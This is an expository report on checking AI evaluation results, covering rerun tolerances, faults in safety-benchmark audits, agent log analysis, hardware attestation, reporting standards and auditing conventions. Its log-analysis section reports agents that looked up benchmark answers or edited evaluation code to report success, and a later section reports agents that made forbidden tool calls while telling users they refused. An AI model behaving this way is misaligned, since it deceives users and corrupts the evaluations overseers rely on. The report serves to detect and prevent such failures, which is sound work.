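Two honestly conducted runs of the same evaluation rarely give identical scores, so a checker needs a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as agreement. The checker should set it before seeing the second score, because afterward it is too easy to decide that whatever gap turned up is small enough.

When two runs use the same questions, the tolerance for the gap between their scores should depend on how often the model's mark on an item changes from one run to the next. The ordinary standard error is the wrong basis because it allows for the luck of drawing easy or hard items, which is the same in both runs. Let d be the expected share of items on which two runs disagree, and n the number of items. If the items vary independently, the gap between the two overall scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n), and about 95% of gaps will fall within 1.96 times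 that.

If two runs agree on 92% of the questions in a 1,000-question test, d is 0.08 and the tolerance is about 1.8 percentage points. For a model that scores 50%, the ordinary standard error would give a tolerance of 4.4 points. A three-point gap would fall within that wider tolerance, although chance alone would seldom produce it.

Running the model twice in advance on the same system can provide a value for d. Where the settings remove randomness, d should be close to zero, and nearly every difference needs to be explained. Averaging several reruns narrows the tolerance, but it can't remove the random variation in the original score, which usually comes from a single run. In the example, no number of reruns would bring the tolerance below about 1.2 points.

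A check with a tolerance of 1.8 points can't rule out a one-point error, so it isn't enough when an error that size would change somebody's decision. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) acknowledge a similar problem in *Auditing the Audit*, where one of their thresholds was 0.02 but two standard errors at their sample size were as large as 0.07.

Totals can agree by accident when errors in opposite directions cancel. A checker should therefore confirm that the items are the same, then set one tolerance for the difference in totals and another for the share of items whose scores differ.

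Knowing the published score can also bias a checker. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a blind "commit-reveal" protocol on a blockchain, a public record that is hard to alter. In such a protocol, each checker first publishes a hash of the result, which hides the number but prevents the checker from changing it, and reveals the number later. In the proposal's pilot study, language models used as graders changed some scores once they were told whose answers they were grading. Blinding protects against that kind of bias, but not against errors in the program that produces the result.

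### When the check itself is faulty

A check is also a chain of software and data steps, and it can fail unnoticed, just as the evaluation it examines can. Li and colleagues documented this in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They edited test items and measured how the scores changed. A change of wording or layout should make little difference, while a change of meaning should often make a large one. They divided the effect of the meaning changes by the effect of the wording and layout changes, so a high ratio was a good sign.

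They describe five ways in which their audit went wrong:

- Some edits never reached the model. One function stored its change in a field that the new scoring code didn't read, so every "edited" prompt for two benchmarks was identical to the original. A test against the older prompt code had put the share of unchanged prompts at 0.2% and 1.8%.
- The answer-extraction code could read only 44% of Qwen's replies on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong. Changes of layout then altered how many replies the code could read, which looked like a change in the model.
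- The scoring departed from the benchmark's own method. In CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes, the code treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Mistral scored 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness and meant nearly the opposite.
- The calculation of uncertainty treated original and edited items as unrelated samples, although they came in pairs.
- The ratio didn't suit every benchmark. In BBQ, which tests for social bias, a fair model should not change its answer when the question names a different group, so a low ratio could mean either a bad benchmark or a fair model.

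The scoring failure took three forms, and Li and colleagues created one of them while repairing the edits that had not reached the model. Their new code for ToxiGen, a test of whether a model recognizes toxic text, compared the probabilities of two possible answers. It retrieved only the 50 most likely next tokens, and on most items neither answer was among them, so the code defaulted to the more common label. As a result, surface edits had exactly zero effect and meaning changes had an effect of 0.2. Since the formula replaces a zero denominator with 0.01, the ratio would have been 20, which would have looked excellent even though the scorer ignored the model's answers on most items. Li and colleagues found the fault only by looking at the underlying probabilities.

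Li and colleagues then drew up six conditions that a result must meet to count as confirmatory, meaning strong enough to rely on. They applied these conditions to their ten results, one for each model on each benchmark. Three were ineligible because the edits or the ratio didn't fit the benchmark, three relied on a scorer that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical test. The remaining two passed every test in use and counted as exploratory. None of the ten could have been confirmatory, because two of the six conditions were still only proposals, so the lack of confirmatory results is not evidence that the benchmarks are bad.

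The study covers only one team's code, and its evidence for the uncertainty fault is thin because there is no before-and-after comparison on the same data. It does show that a careful repair can introduce a new error and still produce publishable numbers. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a history of every fault they found, with the wrong number, how far the fix moved it, and whether the fault was in the original code or came from a repair. They also recommend that each fix come with a test that fails on the old code.

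### Reading what the agent did

All four checks can confirm a score that an agent got by cheating. If an agent found the answers online, its marks still add up, its outputs still pass the grader, and it may find the answers again on a rerun. Evidence of the cheating is in the log, the step-by-step record of an episode. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which logs showed agents looking up a benchmark's dataset, copying a fix from a project's later history, or changing the evaluation code to report success. Logs have also shown errors that lower scores, such as missing tools and refusals that the harness counted as failures.

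A useful log holds everything the agent received, each action and the response to it, and the grader's inputs, rules and decision. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what they are looking for and then confirm that the log contains enough to find it. A reviewer can't tell whether an action was cheating without seeing the agent's instructions. If a language model reviews the logs, people should label a separate set of episodes to measure how often it makes mistakes. The last step is to compare passed and failed episodes, because cheating that occurs only in failed episodes hasn't raised the score.

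Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the TAU-bench airline tasks with 13 models. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether each result deserved a pass, and the researchers checked every question by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. HAL's cleaned version of the benchmark leaves out 24 tasks, but this is not fully independent confirmation because the two teams overlap.

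Without those tasks, the average chance that an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents had only about a 1.6% chance of five straight successes on the excluded tasks. Excluding any 25 tasks that hard would have raised the average about as much, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the tasks were faulty, and the argument that they were rests on the manual review.

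One practical objection to log analysis is that having a strong model read records that run to a million tokens is expensive. Another is that the model can make mistakes, as a model that grades answers can. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one kind of behavior in a finished record is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing extra runs. Their reply is convincing where people have measured the mistakes of the model reading the logs, but much less so where they haven't. Reading a log also doesn't help if the log is wrong. HAL's archives have the grader's actions mixed in, which would mislead any reviewer who didn't know about the fault.

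Log analysis can also come before publication. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes using it to check whether a run of Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges, had worked as intended.

### Proving which program ran

Reproduction is difficult when a developer won't release the model and an evaluator won't release the questions. A partial solution is special hardware that provides a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about what the environment contains.

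*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to run a benchmark inside such an environment. The environment starts from a public software image and provides an attestation to prove it. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions. The environment runs the test, signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, program and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. Users can later ask for proof that they are talking to the model with that hash, which also addresses the problem of hosted models changing without notice.

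The paper's prototype ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B and was slow and expensive. It had to use ordinary processors because the chosen hardware didn't support graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without the protection and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected run therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio between the two unprotected options.

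The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU, which also allowed longer inputs. An attestation for the compressed copy is therefore weak evidence about the full model.

Newer hardware removes much of this overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that has its own security features. For an evaluation, their system signs the hashes of the model, test set, resulting score and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). They report that this adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The baseline was already running in a protected machine, so the figure excludes the overhead of the protection itself.

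Cryptography can in principle do the same job without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. But larger calculations take more work to prove, and Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower. Proving only the scoring takes less work. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) briefly describes a tool that proves a developer computed a standard text-quality score correctly on a stated dataset, without showing the model's outputs. A proof of the scoring alone wouldn't establish that the outputs came from the model in question.

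None of these methods shows that the program was correct. A hash identifies a program whether or not it has faults. If SecEval had run in a trusted environment, the hardware would have attached a valid signature to GPT-5.4's meaningless 0.3%.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) applies the idea to checks on secret software. It makes the same distinction and takes the quality of the auditing tools as given. Imamura adds that a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones. Buyers and regulators can limit this by naming in advance the test and settings they will accept. Researchers have also extracted signing keys from current hardware with equipment that costs less than $1,000, which would let them forge attestations. Imamura therefore wants a neutral third party to host the machines. If the manufacturer later stops trusting a hardware version because of a flaw, attestations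 issued under that version become invalid and someone must rerun the audit.

An attestation is still useful after a fault is found, because it identifies exactly which scores came from the faulty program. But secrecy can make the fault harder to find. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the test program releases only a single combined result, so an outsider has no marks to add up, outputs to regrade or logs to read. The environment could also save those records in encrypted form and sign their hash, so that an approved reviewer could later open them and confirm that nobody had changed them.

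## What reporting standards ask for and what reports disclose

All of these checks depend on what the evaluator kept and is willing to share. An outsider can't regrade outputs that nobody saved, and can't tell from a percentage alone that a grader skipped half of the episodes. Several groups have therefore written standards for what an evaluation report or record should contain. Under most of them, it should describe the test and the model. The standards differ much more on the facts that would show whether the data handling worked, such as how many runs failed and whether anyone checked the grader.

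### Standards for model reports and evaluators

When AI companies release a model, they often publish safety test results in documents called model reports or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for one part of these documents, the benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They note that companies often write these reports under severe time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely and a short, clear checklist more useful.

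Several of STREAM's 28 criteria concern the evaluation pipeline. A report should give the number of test items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the number of runs. If people graded the answers, the report should give how often they agreed. If a language model did the grading, the report should name that model, describe the process, and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other automatic graders.

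The checklist has no item for the version of the harness, for runs that crashed or that the evaluator threw out, or for later corrections. A company whose grader had skipped half of the episodes could fully report its scoring method and number of runs without revealing the problem, or knowing about it. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM rates the reporting, not the evaluation or the company's conclusions about risk. A high rating means that outsiders have enough information to judge the evaluation, and they may still judge it to be bad.

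NIST released AI 800-2, its guidance for people who run benchmarks, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July still linked to the draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes many of the draft's recommendations, including that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and that they qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model received and produced, as an emerging practice.

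The Princeton researchers, who work with members of the team behind HAL, want NIST to go further and make transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating whether an agent is safe. In their tests on TAU-bench, transcripts showed that the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding customers the wrong amount, which accuracy scores could not have shown. They also want evaluators to report how much results vary from run to run.

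NIST has since published other drafts. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) lists changes in release speed and in the demands on an organization's resources among the possible effects of documentation. Someone has to spend time on every item added to a standard. In August, NIST asked people who run AI evaluations or use the reports to comment on a further draft, AI 200-2.

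The July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It has the most detailed advice on data handling of any of these documents. Besides keeping the logs and code versions described in the first section, evaluators should number each version of an evaluation so that readers can tell a bug fix from a design change. They should check an automatic grader against human judgments on a representative sample, and record which settings they tried and discarded. When they find a bug, they should decide whether to rerun the affected part and record what they did.

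Most of this advice concerns what evaluators should keep, and much less of it concerns what they should publish. An evaluator could follow nearly all of it and still release one percentage. The guide also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. Tests of agents are outside its main scope, although the network intends to give them particular attention next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

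Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends maximum transparency by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a publication of the federal industry department (ISED). It says evaluators should at least disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

The Canadian guidance is strong on grading. If a language model marked the answers, the report should include that model's version, its prompt and the extent of human auditing. The institute gives the example of a grader counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests. If the grader regularly mistakes one kind of reply for a refusal, the error will push every score in the same direction. Human spot checks could reveal this error. The guidance has no specific advice on failed runs or on correcting a published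 score.

### Formats for the records themselves

Other projects standardize the data behind a report. Every Eval Ever, a database format that Batzner and colleagues maintain, stores each evaluation run as one structured file. The file records who ran the test, where the result came from, which model was tested, how it was accessed, the settings, and the scores. An optional second file holds the prompt, output and score for every item. The format also marks whether a result came from the model's developer or an independent party.

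Few of the fields are compulsory, because Batzner and colleagues want to include old results whose settings nobody wrote down. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of using a default value. This is sensible for a historical collection, but a valid record may contain little beyond a score and its source.

The format's best feature for this subject is how it handles mistakes. Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it, so a contributor who finds an error has to file an explicit correction or retraction, which anyone who used the old number can then see.

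*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a reporting format for agents. A rollout card contains the records of the episodes ("rollouts" in the paper), the rule that turned them into a score, and a "drops manifest", which lists the parts of the records the scoring program read, the episodes it excluded and the information it discarded. For example, a program might read only the final result of each episode and ignore how long each action took. Readers would learn from the manifest that they can't study speed from the score and have to return to the full records.

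A rollout card also records failures and cancellations, storing a crash as a change in the episode's status. In many harnesses, a crash interrupts the logging, so crashed episodes leave the least evidence, even though they most need explaining.

Masters and colleagues reanalyzed such records published by other researchers, including some from GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. In 1,002 of the 4,855 cases where the written reply was scored as safe (about 21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call anyway, usually while telling the user that it refused. The published files contained both the replies and the tool calls, so nobody had to run the agents again.

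The table compares these standards on five facts about data handling. It leaves out AI 800-2 because NIST may change the draft.

| Standard | Software versions | Failed or excluded runs | Grader validation | Item-level outputs | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **STREAM** | Tested model and grading model, but not the harness | No | Yes | One example item and response | No |
| **International network's guide** | Yes, including the exact code | Keep records of debugging runs and discarded settings, but no count beside the score | Yes, against human judgments | Keep them | Version numbers mark bug fixes, but no procedure for published scores |
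| **Canadian guidance** | Tested model, grading model and how the measure was computed | No | Yes, by saying how far people audited the marks | No, although it recommends describing the data in detail | No |
| **Every Eval Ever** | Optional | Not among the main fields | Not among the main fields | Optional | Yes, by correction or retraction |
| **Rollout cards** | Version of the scoring rule, where available | Yes | Not part of the card | Yes, unless privacy, licensing or size prevents it | Not part of the card |

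To cover all five, an evaluator would have to combine several standards, for instance by publishing a rollout card with the grading information STREAM asks for and submitting the result to Every Eval Ever. The column for failed runs has the most gaps, although several of the errors described in earlier sections came from episodes or requests that failed unnoticed.

### What evaluation software shows about failures

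Masters and colleagues also examined whether software reports failed runs. They chose 50 popular code repositories, including agent harnesses, evaluation libraries, benchmarks and programs for training models by trial and error. For each repository, they selected one version of the code and traced how it handled failures, such as an empty model response, a grader crash, an unreadable answer or an episode that stopped early.

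None of the 50 repositories showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Masters and colleagues found that 31 dropped failures without any visible count, 11 included them in the score, for example as zeros, and 9 logged them elsewhere. These counts total 51 because one repository treats failures differently on different tests and was counted twice.

The choice of how to score missing submissions can change a comparison. In one pair of results on SWE-bench Verified, an agent called SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of 500 problems, and an agent called Agentless submitted nothing for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing submissions count as failures, and by 13.3 points if the scorer leaves them out. Both rules are defensible, but readers can't tell how much the rule matters unless they know how many submissions were missing.

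Masters and colleagues surveyed widely used software and did not choose the 50 repositories at random. They looked at what the programs display, and a careful team could still count the failures by hand and report them in a paper. But a team can only report failures it knows about, and the 31 cases without a visible count make failures hard to notice. The result is stronger evidence about weak controls than a survey of papers would be, because it shows that evaluators themselves may not have the number of failures.

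### What benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) wrote *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two sources that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't decide which to cite. The sources had used different software to run the model, and the official version had changed in the meantime.

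They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, meaning question sets and programming exercises in which the model only has to produce an answer. Each paper could earn 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five areas:

- the identity of the benchmark, including its version, the items used and the grader
- the harness, including its tools, stopping rule and software environment (this applied only to agents)
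- the settings of the model
- the cost of running the test
- a count of failures by type

The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, partly because its failure table separates unreadable replies, invalid actions and episodes that hit a limit. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test for general assistants, scored lowest, at 0.20. No agent paper reported what it cost to run the models, and none identified its software environment precisely. Several gave a label, but a label's owner can attach it to different software at any time. A digest, which is a hash of the environment's contents, would avoid this problem.

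One person did the scoring in a single pass, and some marks are hard to reconcile. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing power used in training. SWE-bench got zero even though its paper also reported the computing time for training a model. If MBPP had scored zero as well, the static average would have been 0.59, still well above the average for agents.

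The cost area is more likely than the harness area to have pulled down the agent papers' average. All eight agent papers scored zero on cost, while the static papers averaged 0.50. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness area was responsible, but their table shows otherwise, since the agent papers would average 0.36 without it. Twelve papers are too few to conclude much about agent research in general. They also all introduced benchmarks, so they can't show how well companies or leaderboards document the scores they publish today.

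### What three model reports disclosed

The best evidence on companies' own reports comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked three reports from spring 2025 (OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro) against the STREAM reporting standard. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers rated each criterion separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent the ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them. This method is much more reliable than having one person rate the reports once, but all three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were testing reports against their own standard.

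Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, and counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. Each of 8 criteria was fully met by at least one report for at least one benchmark, and each of another 8 was partly met. No report met the remaining 7 for any benchmark. Individual reports did much worse than this combined best. The table shows the range across reports, counting criteria met fully or partly.

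| Report | Criteria met for a benchmark |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI o3** | 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for long answers about biological risk |
| **Claude 4** | At most 11 of 23 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | At most 5 of 19 |

None of the reports included an example question from a benchmark, a full account of how the company got the best performance from its model, or a description of a result that would have proved the report's conclusion wrong. Other omissions differed by company, and each could have improved its report by copying something from a competitor. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but left out human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but left out the intervals.

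The virology test, which asks a model to find problems in a laboratory procedure, also shows how much one missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older model o1 scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. The test's makers later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report stated which format it used and came out before the recommendation, so this was not concealment. But OpenAI didn't explain that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

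Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reports from that time were probably worse. Because all three came out before STREAM, the comparison can't show how much companies disclose in their 2026 system cards or whether the checklist has changed anything.

### Five additions that would have exposed known errors

Unlike these standards, Liu works backward from the errors in HAL and τ²-bench, asking what extra information would have revealed each one. Most of the resulting proposals require only a few lines of code, and none changes a task or a scoring rule.

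The most useful figure to report is the graded fraction. With it, HAL's entry for the Generalist agent would have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", and a reader could have worked out that the true accuracy might be anywhere from 0.30 to about 0.79, too wide a range for a comparison with Tool-Calling.

For costs, Liu recommends that leaderboards count each model call once, either by adding up only the outermost record of each call or by removing duplicate records that share a reply identifier. Liu also recommends publishing the ratio of the total over all records to the total without duplicates. A ratio of exactly two would point to double counting. This check would have been useful for HAL, whose reported costs were 36.5% too high overall.

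Each action in a log should be labeled as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. Better still, the grader could replay its reference actions in a separate copy of the environment, so that they never enter the agent's record.

Every score should also come with the versions of the grader and task data that produced it. When maintainers regrade old results, they should publish a table of the tasks whose results changed. The regrading program should stop with an error if too many replayed actions give a different response from the original. τ²-bench's regrading command only printed warnings, and a volunteer has proposed an optional limit on such mismatches. τ²-bench has begun to show results from its old and new major versions on separate pages, with a warning not to compare them.

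Finally, an archive should include a machine-readable list of its known errors, with the affected records and the rule for correcting them. Unlike the notes on HAL's website, this list would reach everyone who downloads the data after the maintainers add it. It still wouldn't reach people with older copies unless their software checks for updates.

These proposals are based on past errors, so they may miss different ones in the future. On SecEval, the graded fraction would have been 100%, because the grader marked GPT-5.4's error messages as answers. An evaluator would have needed a separate count of failed requests to see the problem. None of the five additions would have exposed METR's faulty penalty either, because that error came after the marking.

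### Reasons to withhold information

Publishing some evaluation material could cause harm. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain correct instructions for building one, and a report on how testers got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. The Canadian guidance recommends withholding such material from the public and describing how the evaluators created and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

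Contamination is a reason to withhold even harmless test material. If questions and answers are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the skill being tested. ISED warns that withholding a small part of a test may not be enough, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training material. It doesn't specify how much evaluators should withhold, but suggests that only a large share would reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. A much higher score on the public part would suggest contamination.

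Companies also have trade secrets, such as unreleased models and internal software. SecureBio, an independent organization that tests AI models for biological risks, lets developers see its reports before publication and mark confidential business information for removal. Developers can't have results removed just for being unfavorable.

These reasons conflict with some of the standards. Regrading requires the model's output for each item, and those outputs can reveal the questions. SecureBio reports only summary statistics on its private tests so that developers can't find out which tasks their model failed and train for them. This protects the test, but outsiders can't recalculate the total score, let alone regrade the answers.

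The usual reply is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The Canadian guidance distinguishes three groups: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organizations, and the model's developer, who may need to know about a weakness to fix it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. When Reed and colleagues rated reports, they accepted such statements in place of the missing details.

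The value of a statement like this depends on what the independent body did. "We have received the full test set" is weak support for a score. "We regraded 200 randomly chosen answers and agreed with 197 of the marks" is much stronger support and reveals no more about the questions.

Rollout cards disclose omissions, so readers at least know how much is missing. Each card lists the missing fields or episodes, with the reasons, and labels the rest as complete, redacted, available on request, derived from the original, or only a description.

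SecureBio goes further and says whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions of an assessment. This is the most useful of the replies because readers learn whether the public version should be enough to support the conclusions or whether they would need the redacted material to check them.

Readers have to take SecureBio's word for this. AI companies sometimes pay the costs of its assessments, although SecureBio discloses the funding and does not accept money that depends on the result. But the rule makes SecureBio commit to a specific claim, which a government reviewer with the full report could later show to be false. That is much harder to do when a report just has parts missing. SecureBio also promises to publish corrections when it finds errors.

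The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to questions, answers and methods of attack, and seldom to the facts that show whether a pipeline worked. Publishing the graded fraction, the number of failed requests and the grader's rate of agreement with people would neither reveal answers nor help anyone build a weapon. A company that considers its harness a trade secret could publish a hash of the code, which would let an approved reviewer confirm the version later.

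### Why full disclosure does not prove control

An evaluator can publish everything these standards ask for and still have a weakly controlled pipeline. As Liu points out, openness does not replace an audit. HAL published its records, but its errors remained for about a year because nobody had checked the records.

An honest report can also be wrong, because evaluators describe what they meant the pipeline to do and often can't see that it did something else. If Li and colleagues had written up their audit before finding its faults, they would have reported that they edited the test prompts, even though the model never received the edits on two benchmarks. METR likewise described the curve it intended to fit, while its code fitted a slightly different one. A checklist can be used to confirm that a description is present, but someone has to compare the description with the software and the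 records to learn whether it is true.

Automatic format checks don't solve this problem. Every Eval Ever's software confirms that a record has the required fields and that they contain the right type of data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply a similar program with their own format, and note that it would accept a temperature of 999. (Temperature controls how random a model's replies are, and evaluators normally set it between 0 and 2.) Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose not to reject odd values because an unusual setting may be deliberate.

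Poor disclosure is weak evidence that an evaluation went wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and they stress that a paper scoring 0.20 may describe careful work by people who didn't write down the details.

Grader validation is the item in these standards closest to evidence of control, because it involves reporting the result of a test. But if evaluators compare the grader with human judgments only on complete, readable replies, they won't learn how it handles empty ones. Evaluators could also test other controls and report how many planted faults each one caught.

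Moghadasi and Ghaderi think that stricter peer review would help less than having the harness generate a report at the end of each run, and they provide short additions that do this for two existing harnesses. This is a good idea because an automatic report includes settings that people forget to record. But a faulty program will record wrong numbers just as consistently, as happened with HAL's automatically calculated costs.

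## How auditors and official statisticians qualify figures from weak systems

Even with full disclosure, readers still have to judge how far to trust a figure. Auditors make this judgment for their readers, often at companies that keep poor records. They have a small set of conclusions, each with its own wording, for figures that are sound, wrong in one place, wrong throughout, or impossible to check. Government auditors and official statisticians have similar systems.

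### What an assurance engagement involves

ISAE 3000 is the general international standard for auditing information other than past financial results, such as a company's report on its carbon emissions. In an assurance engagement, an auditor gathers enough good evidence to state a conclusion that gives other people more confidence in the information. The standard applies to assurance reports dated on or after December 15, 2015, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) is the edition for use in Malaysia.

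Suppose a company reports that its factory emitted 12,000 tons of carbon dioxide last year. The company is responsible for the emissions, and it may have calculated the total itself or hired a consultant. Someone engages the auditor, and investors and regulators use the result. One organization can fill several of these roles, but the auditor must be independent, and the auditor's conclusion must serve someone other than the company.

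The auditor compares the reported figure with the one that the stated rules, called criteria, should have produced. A difference is a misstatement, whether intentional or not. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, explains that criteria are reliable if different auditors would apply them with reasonably consistent results. If a company has only a vague idea of what counts as an emission, the auditor has nothing to check the figure against and should turn down the job.

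ISAE 3000 also limits how much clients can influence the result. If a client restricts the work so tightly that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the auditor must refuse the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. If a client wants to change the terms partway through, the auditor needs a reasonable justification for agreeing and cannot disregard the evidence already collected.

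Auditors judge evidence by quantity and quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and a document is more reliable than a later conversation. Records from the company's own systems are more reliable when its controls work. The auditor must also ask management for written statements, such as confirmation that it has handed over everything relevant, but these can't replace other evidence.

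### Reasonable and limited assurance

Under reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor still cannot be certain because, as the AUASB points out, auditors test selected items, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The auditor states the conclusion in a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the emissions figure is properly prepared, in all material respects, based on the stated criteria."

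In limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of missing a material error. The auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, and check whether trends and ratios look sensible. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the figure is materially wrong.

An auditor who had looked at very little could truthfully write that sentence. For this reason, a limited assurance report must state that it gives substantially lower assurance than a reasonable assurance report would, and it ordinarily describes the work in more detail. Readers need that description because auditors don't normally put a number on assurance. According to the AUASB, limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so two reports with identical conclusions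 can be based on very different amounts of work. If a wrong conclusion would do users enough harm, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful to them.

Even in a limited assurance engagement, ISAE 3000 requires an auditor who suspects a material error to keep investigating until it is clear whether there is one.

The two levels also differ in how closely the auditor examines controls. For limited assurance, the auditor considers the process that produced the figure. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that the company has put them in place, which requires more than asking staff. The auditor may also have to test how well the controls work, depending on what other evidence is available.

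### How auditors choose a conclusion

*Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of sample reports by staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), describes an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions, alone or together with other errors. If the auditor has enough evidence and finds no material error, the conclusion is unmodified, or "clean". Otherwise, the type of conclusion depends on whether the problem is a known error or missing evidence, and on how far it extends.

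| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **Known error** | Qualified conclusion: sound except for the effect of a named matter | Adverse conclusion: the information as a whole is materially wrong |
| **Missing evidence** | Qualified conclusion: sound except for the possible effect of a named matter | Disclaimer of conclusion: the auditor can't reach a conclusion |

In ISAE 3000, "pervasive" has a wider meaning than in everyday use. A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the information, or if it affects one part that makes up a substantial share of the whole. A problem with a disclosure is also pervasive if that disclosure is fundamental to users' understanding. The auditor has to judge each of these, and the standard sets no numerical threshold.

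An auditor gives an adverse conclusion when they have evidence that the information is wrong, and a disclaimer when they couldn't tell whether it is right. People may read a disclaimer as a milder adverse conclusion, but the information it covers may be entirely right.

Evidence can be missing because of an accident, because the auditor arrived too late to observe something, or because the company refused access. Evidence doesn't count as missing if the auditor can't carry out one test but can answer the same question with another. When evidence is missing and the auditor also knows of a material error, the report has to describe both, so the auditor can't use a disclaimer to avoid mentioning the error. In some cases the auditor may withdraw from the work instead.

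If a company's own statement properly describes its error, the auditor normally still gives a qualified or adverse conclusion on the matter itself. The exception is an engagement whose terms require a conclusion on the company's statement. The auditor then gives an unqualified conclusion, because the statement is accurate, but adds a paragraph that directs readers to the admission. This paragraph, called an emphasis of matter, never changes the conclusion, and auditors also use it to point out important facts in sound reports.

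### A sample qualified report

In one IAASB sample, an auditor working to reasonable assurance on a company's yearly sustainability report couldn't get enough evidence about one matter, and judged it material but not pervasive. The auditor therefore concluded that the report is fairly presented "except for the possible effect of the matter" described in the next section of the auditor's report. If the auditor had found an actual error, the opinion would leave out the word "possible".

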